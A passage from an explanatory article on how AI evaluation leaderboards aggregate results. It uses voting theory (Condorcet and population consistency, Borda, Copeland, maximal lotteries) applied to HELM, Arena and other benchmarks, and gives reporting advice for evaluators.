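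Most of these contradictions disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged the results over all instructions. They found no cycle among 20 models when they showed each pair of answers in both orders, and a few cycles when they used one randomly chosen order per comparison. An evaluator who finds a cycle in a judge's verdicts should therefore check for bias from answer order before attributing the cycle to the models. The averages used the strength of the judge's preference, so they are not quite majority verdicts, and counting the instructions each model won could give a different result for a close pair.

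### Orderings that cannot form a cycle

Some patterns of orderings rule out cycles altogether. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues tested for three of them, again with metrics as voters:

- **Single-peaked:** the models can stand in a line so that each metric has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction.
- **Group-separable:** any set of models divides into two groups that no metric mixes, so each metric puts one group entirely above the other.
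- **Distance-restricted:** any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

HELM's results on questions about human ageing are single-peaked for three models. GPT-4-1106 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time and GPT-4-0613 on length. When the models are ordered GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, the middle one does not come last on any metric. A majority cycle among three models requires each to come last at least once, so these results could not produce one. GPT-4-0613 beat each of the other two by two metrics to one.

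The first two conditions guarantee a full majority ranking when the number of voters is odd. All three are sufficient but not necessary, as results from three benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | At least one condition holds | Majorities form a full ranking | A Condorcet winner exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (3,965 winners in 4,731 cases) | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB (63 datasets) | 27% | 81% | 95% |
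| OpenML (80 datasets) | 5% | 50% | 76% |

In each case, three metrics serve as the voters. For HELM they are accuracy, time and length, applied to 83 sets of three to nine language models in 57 subjects. PMLB compares six classifiers by accuracy and two kinds of robustness, and OpenML compares seven by accuracy and two running times. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 HELM subjects by searching many combinations of models and metrics for any cycle. The first row of the table gives the rate for particular sets, so the two results don't contradict each other.

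The choice of voters strongly affects these rates. With three versions of accuracy as voters, majorities in HELM always formed a full ranking. With two versions of accuracy and one efficiency metric, they did so in 99.9% of cases, and with one version of accuracy and two efficiency metrics, in 81%. When two of three voters are nearly identical, their shared ordering decides almost every majority. A benchmark may therefore avoid cycles just because many of its metrics are near-copies.

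A Condorcet winner can also depend on which questions the benchmark includes. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions with replacement for every HELM case that had a full ranking. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the resampled sets, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

### What happens when the parts are merged?

A rule satisfies both Condorcet consistency and population consistency if every set of tasks that an evaluator reports on has at least one weak Condorcet winner and the rule selects all such winners. This holds because the pairwise margins between agents add when sets of tasks are merged.

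The absence of majority cycles removes the conflict only if it holds for every part of the benchmark, for the whole, and for any larger set that the whole later joins. In the nine-task proof of the conflict, the whole has a majority ranking, CAB, but the six coding tasks form a cycle. Merging parts that have no cycles can also create one. The tasks ABC and BCA contain no majority cycle, and neither does the single task CAB, but the three together do. This merger breaks neither criterion, because no agent wins both parts. But the evaluator now has to name a winner for a cycle, and the next merger may reverse that choice.

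Single-peakedness is more useful here than the absence of cycles alone, because removing tasks can't destroy it, though adding tasks can, since new tasks may need a different line. A quick test is to count the agents that come last on at least one task. Only the agents at the two ends of the line can come last, so a benchmark with three or more such agents is not single-peaked. The pentathlon fails this test, although it has a Condorcet winner, C.

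The rates for HELM, PMLB and OpenML do not show how often real mergers cause reversals, because they come from treating metrics as voters within one subject or dataset, while population consistency usually concerns tasks. None of the studies discussed here splits a benchmark into two parts, applies a Condorcet rule to each and counts how often an agent that wins both parts loses on the full benchmark. The language groups in LMArena disagreed about the best model, so they don't test population consistency.

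The published AgentBench results show that no Condorcet rule can violate population consistency when the benchmark's eight tasks are split into two groups. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. In any split, one group excludes web shopping, so GPT-4 beats every rival on every task in that group and wins it. GPT-4 is therefore the only agent that could win both groups, and it also wins across all eight tasks.

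There is no such guarantee for benchmarks with closer results. For a Condorcet winner C to displace an agent A that won both parts, C must beat A in one part by a larger margin than any loss to A in the other. The part where C beats A must also have no strong Condorcet winner. Both conditions are most likely when several agents are nearly tied for first, as they were when Borda and the majority disagreed in the prompt test.

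## How an evaluator can state what a rule gives up

In the prompt test, Condorcet rules, Borda and plurality chose three different winners from the same five tasks. An evaluator who publishes only one of those results hides how much the winner depended on the rule. The evaluator could fix this by briefly stating what the rule guarantees and what it gives up.

### What the theorem adds to a report

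Suppose a company applies Copeland's rule to the nine-task benchmark. A shares first place on coding and wins on office work, but C wins overall, so a reader may suspect a mistake. The company can cite the impossibility theorem, which shows that every Condorcet rule produces such a reversal on some benchmark, though not necessarily on this one. It can also explain that, in exchange, the rule picked the agent that beat both rivals.

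Lanctot and colleagues argue that an evaluator who chooses a rule communicates which properties matter most. They cite *Axioms Should Explain Solutions*, in which Procaccia (2019) argues that axioms should help explain outcomes to the people affected, not just persuade a designer. He takes as his model Spliddit, a website that divides rent among housemates. The site might tell a user that she valued her room at $245 more than its price, and that no other room would have given her a better deal.

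Procaccia is less satisfied with voting. Condorcet consistency explains a result well, but only when there is a Condorcet winner. Population consistency connects several profiles, so voters would have to imagine ballots that nobody cast. Evaluators have an easier time because coding tasks and office tasks are real parts of one benchmark. They can say "A came first on both parts, so A comes first overall", provided some agent wins both parts. *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) proves that axioms can explain any Borda result in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of candidates, so the explanation for a leaderboard of twenty models can still be long.

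Lanctot and colleagues also answer a call in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) for evaluators to explain how they aggregate results. One of the paper's examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

### Can an evaluator pick the axiom that suits the winner?

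An axiom covers every possible profile but, like the theorem, doesn't show how often violations occur. If one agent dominates every benchmark a company uses, the company may give up nothing in practice. *Camels, Dummy, and the Importance of Context* makes the related point that an axiom may not be meaningful in a practical setting.

An evaluator can also choose the axiom after seeing the results. In the prompt test, someone who favoured prompt 6 could appeal to Condorcet consistency. Supporters of prompt 3 or prompt 2 could appeal to population consistency, because Borda and plurality both satisfy it.

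An evaluator can answer much of the objection about frequency by checking whether the failure occurred in its own data and reporting the result. Selective reporting is a real problem, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates it on Arena (formerly LMArena). To guard against opportunism, the evaluator can commit to a rule in advance. But an evaluator that knows last year's results can often guess which rule will favour which agent, so it should also explain why the rule suits the intended use.

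### Seven steps

1. Decide whether readers need a winner, a ranking or probabilities. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly begins with the purpose of the evaluation and the context of use.
2. State what counts as a voter and how much weight each voter has. A benchmark, a category and a single question are all possible voters.
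3. Publish the rule before seeing the results, together with the list of agents, the treatment of ties and missing results, and the splits planned for step 7.
4. Publish the margin matrix. If every task ranks every agent, readers can use it to check all the rules in the table below except plurality. They also need each task's ordering to try other weights or splits. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.
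5. State whether there is a strong Condorcet winner, and give its narrowest margin. In the pentathlon, C leads each rival by 1, so reversing one result against either would end its status.
6. Run one rule from each side, such as Copeland and Borda. If both name the same sole winner, the choice between them did not affect first place. If they disagree, publish both results but keep the winner under the rule chosen in step 3.
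7. Split the tasks in ways that matter to readers, such as coding and office work, and check whether any agent that wins both parts also wins overall.

Agreement between rules can reassure people even when no axiom explains the result. Procaccia helped launch RoboVote, a voting website that some groups used to choose papers for awards. Some users asked for a better explanation of their result. When there was no Condorcet winner, he could sometimes point out that several simple rules agreed with the site's choice.

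The evaluator should choose the splits in advance, because n tasks can be divided into two parts in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, and a search through them may turn up a reversal that matters to nobody. The pentathlon has 15 splits. Under Copeland, an agent that wins both parts loses its share of first place in only two of them. One separates events 2 and 3 from the rest, and the other separates events 2 and 4. These are the same case, since events 3 and 4 have the same ordering. If evaluators routinely published such checks, they would also provide the missing evidence on how often reversals occur.

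Step 2 needs extra care when an evaluator runs only part of a large suite to save money. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether the subset is representative. For every agent and every r, the share of the subset's metrics that place the agent in the top r must be within ε of the share in the full suite. If a subset passes, any scoring rule gives approximately the same result on it as on the full suite. With m agents, the subset needs on the order of log(m)/ε² metrics, however large the suite is.

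This test isn't enough for Condorcet rules, because it checks how often each agent finishes in each place, not how often one agent beats another. Three tasks that rank the agents ABC, BCA and CAB give each agent one first, one second and one third place. Three tasks that rank them ACB, CBA and BAC do the same, but reverse every pairwise majority. An evaluator who uses a Condorcet rule should therefore compare the pairwise margins on the smaller set with those on the full suite, at least for a sample of agents.

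### What each rule guarantees and loses

In this table, "yes" means the guarantee holds for every profile, and "no" means it fails for at least one profile with three or more agents.

| Rule | Strong Condorcet winner wins alone | Agent that wins both parts wins overall | Immune to clones | Another cost | Pentathlon result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | No | Ignores all places below first | A and C tie |
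| Borda | No | Yes | No | Other agents can change the order of a pair | A and C tie |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No | Three agents in a cycle always tie | C |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | No | Yes | Fails reinforcement for rankings too | C |
| Schulze | Yes | No | Yes | Fails reinforcement for rankings too | C |
| Kemeny | Yes | No, but consistent for whole rankings | No | Hard to compute and check | CAB |
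| Maximal lotteries | Yes | No, but consistent for whole lotteries | Yes | Doing better can lower an agent's probability | C with probability 1 |

Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, partly because they also satisfy *agenda consistency*, which concerns lists of agents instead of sets of tasks. Suppose two lists of agents overlap, and a lottery includes only agents on both. That lottery is maximal for the combined list exactly when it is maximal for each list separately. This helps an evaluator who tests agents in overlapping groups.

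### Two statements for the pentathlon

An organiser who puts Condorcet consistency first could publish this:

> To name a winner, we gave each of the five events one vote. Before the first event, we chose Copeland's rule because we wanted an agent that beats every rival on most events to win alone. C beat A and B by 3 events to 2 each, so C wins. Under this rule, an agent can come first in two separate groups of events and still not come first overall, as happened to A. A tied with C for first place on events 2 and 3 combined, and all three agents tied on events 1, 4 and 5 combined. Under Borda, A and C would have shared the overall win. Events 3 and 4 produced the same ordering, and if we had counted only one of them, A would have won under both rules.

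An organiser who puts population consistency first could publish this instead:

> We wanted to name the best agent, or several if they tied, and we gave each of the five events one vote. Before the first event, we chose Borda because we also publish results for groups of events, and we wanted an agent that comes first in two separate groups to come first in the two combined. A and C tied for first with 6 points each, and B scored 3. Borda can deny sole first place to an agent that beat every rival, and it did so here. C beat both A and B by 3 events to 2 and would have won alone under Copeland's rule. The tie also depends on which agents entered. If a near-copy of B had finished just behind B in every event, A would have beaten C by 10 points to 9. Events 3 and 4 produced the same ordering, and if we had counted only one of them, A would have won under both rules.

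Both statements include the sentence about events 3 and 4, and it may matter more than the choice of rule. An organiser who thinks the two events test the same skill should decide how much weight to give them before arguing about axioms.

### How current leaderboards combine results

LMArena's *Arena-Rank* presents the software behind Arena's vote-based leaderboards, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to votes between pairs of answers. When every pair of agents meets equally often, the fitted ranking matches the Borda order, so these leaderboards are closer to the scoring rules. They don't guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first.

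Arena doesn't sample every pair of models equally often. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it reweights votes so that its sampling choices don't bias the scores. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which weights each vote in inverse proportion to the probability of sampling that pair.

How votes are reweighted can decide whether population consistency fails. In the earlier example with two uneven batches, A led in both, but B came first after merging, by 77% to 63%. If each vote's weight depends on how often its pair met in that batch, the merged rates become 75% for A and 65% for B, and A stays first. If the weight depends on how often the pair met overall, the merged rates don't change and B still comes first, because A and B each met their only opponent, C, 100 times. An evaluator who reweights votes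 should therefore state which probabilities the weights are based on.

Arena has already published its ranking software and some of its votes, and it shows the range of ranks each model could have, given the confidence intervals. That range reflects uncertainty in the scores, but it doesn't show how the order would change under another rule. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also explains corrections for two biases it found in some votes in May 2026. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote earlier parts of the conversation.

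Arena's leaderboard for agents works differently. According to Arena's description at the June 2026 launch, it randomly assigns models to users' sessions, estimates each model's effect on several signals, such as whether the user marked the task a success, and averages those effects. On 18 November, Arena introduced a new Agent Arena Index. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* lists six indexes in the revised leaderboard.

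The launch method guarantees neither Condorcet consistency nor population consistency. If each signal counts as a voter, an agent can beat every rival on most signals and still have a lower average than one of them. Merging the sessions from two periods can also reverse a result, as it can with category means, because some signals come from only some sessions. For example, the original steerability score used only sessions in which a user corrected the agent.

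On 30 September, Arena changed that score because it gave no credit to agents that got things right the first time. The change was sensible, and Arena explained it publicly. But Arena also noted that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections, so it could see which models would benefit. An evaluator that has to change a rule after seeing results should publish both versions for a while, so that readers can separate changes in the method from changes in the agents.

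Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index 방법론*, the Korean edition of its methodology, defines version 1.5 of the index as the equally weighted average of scores on DeepSWE v1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA. Suppose agent A scores 61, 61 and 50 on these, and agent B scores 60 on all three. A beats B on two of the three benchmarks, but B leads the index by 60 to 57.3.

If each benchmark is one voter with a fixed weight, this kind of index satisfies population consistency. The guarantee doesn't extend to sets of individual questions, because the index averages within each benchmark first. It also doesn't cover changes to which benchmarks the index includes. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0 of the firm's main index as an average of ten benchmarks, and the current version has nine.

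### Minorities of users

A leaderboard can satisfy either criterion and still serve a large minority badly. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine six models and a population in which 60% of users rank them ABCDEF and 40% rank them FEDCBA. A beats every other model by 60% to 40%, so it is the strong Condorcet winner. Copeland, Borda and Bradley–Terry all rank the models ABCDEF. If users try only the top three, 40% of them see only the three models they like least.

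This problem can't be detected from the margin matrix. A second population has exactly the same pairwise percentages, but every user's favourite is A, B or C, so the top three suit everyone. Every rule in the table except plurality uses only margins and so can't distinguish the two populations. Plurality would put F second in the first population, but it isn't a general solution, because several near-copies of F could split the minority's first places.

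The researchers propose a different requirement, *local stability*. For each k and each model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users may prefer that model to every model in the top k. The ranking ABCDEF fails at k = 3 because 40% of users prefer F to A, B and C, which exceeds the limit of one third. Moving F to third place fixes this and leaves A first.

Local stability allows any model to come first, because its limit at k = 1 is 100% of users. An evaluator can therefore move the Condorcet winner to the top of a stable ranking while weakening the stability guarantee by a limited amount. The new top k still contains the old top k − 1, so the share of users who prefer any given excluded model to every model in the top k can't exceed 1/(k − 1). At k = 5, for instance, the limit rises from 20% to 25%.

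Haghtalab and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users of 20 leading models on Arena. They based the users' preferences on separate rankings for 20 categories of prompt. When users within a category mostly agreed, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability at k = 4 and k = 5. With more varied users, it did so only at k = 5, and with the most varied, it was stable throughout. Both of the researchers' own methods were stable at every k. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many real users the current ranking leaves out.

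The new methods also have to choose which pairs of models to show each user, so an evaluator can't simply apply them to votes it has already collected. It can still publish separate results for each language or type of prompt next to the overall ranking, which would reveal a divided population if preferences differ between these groups.
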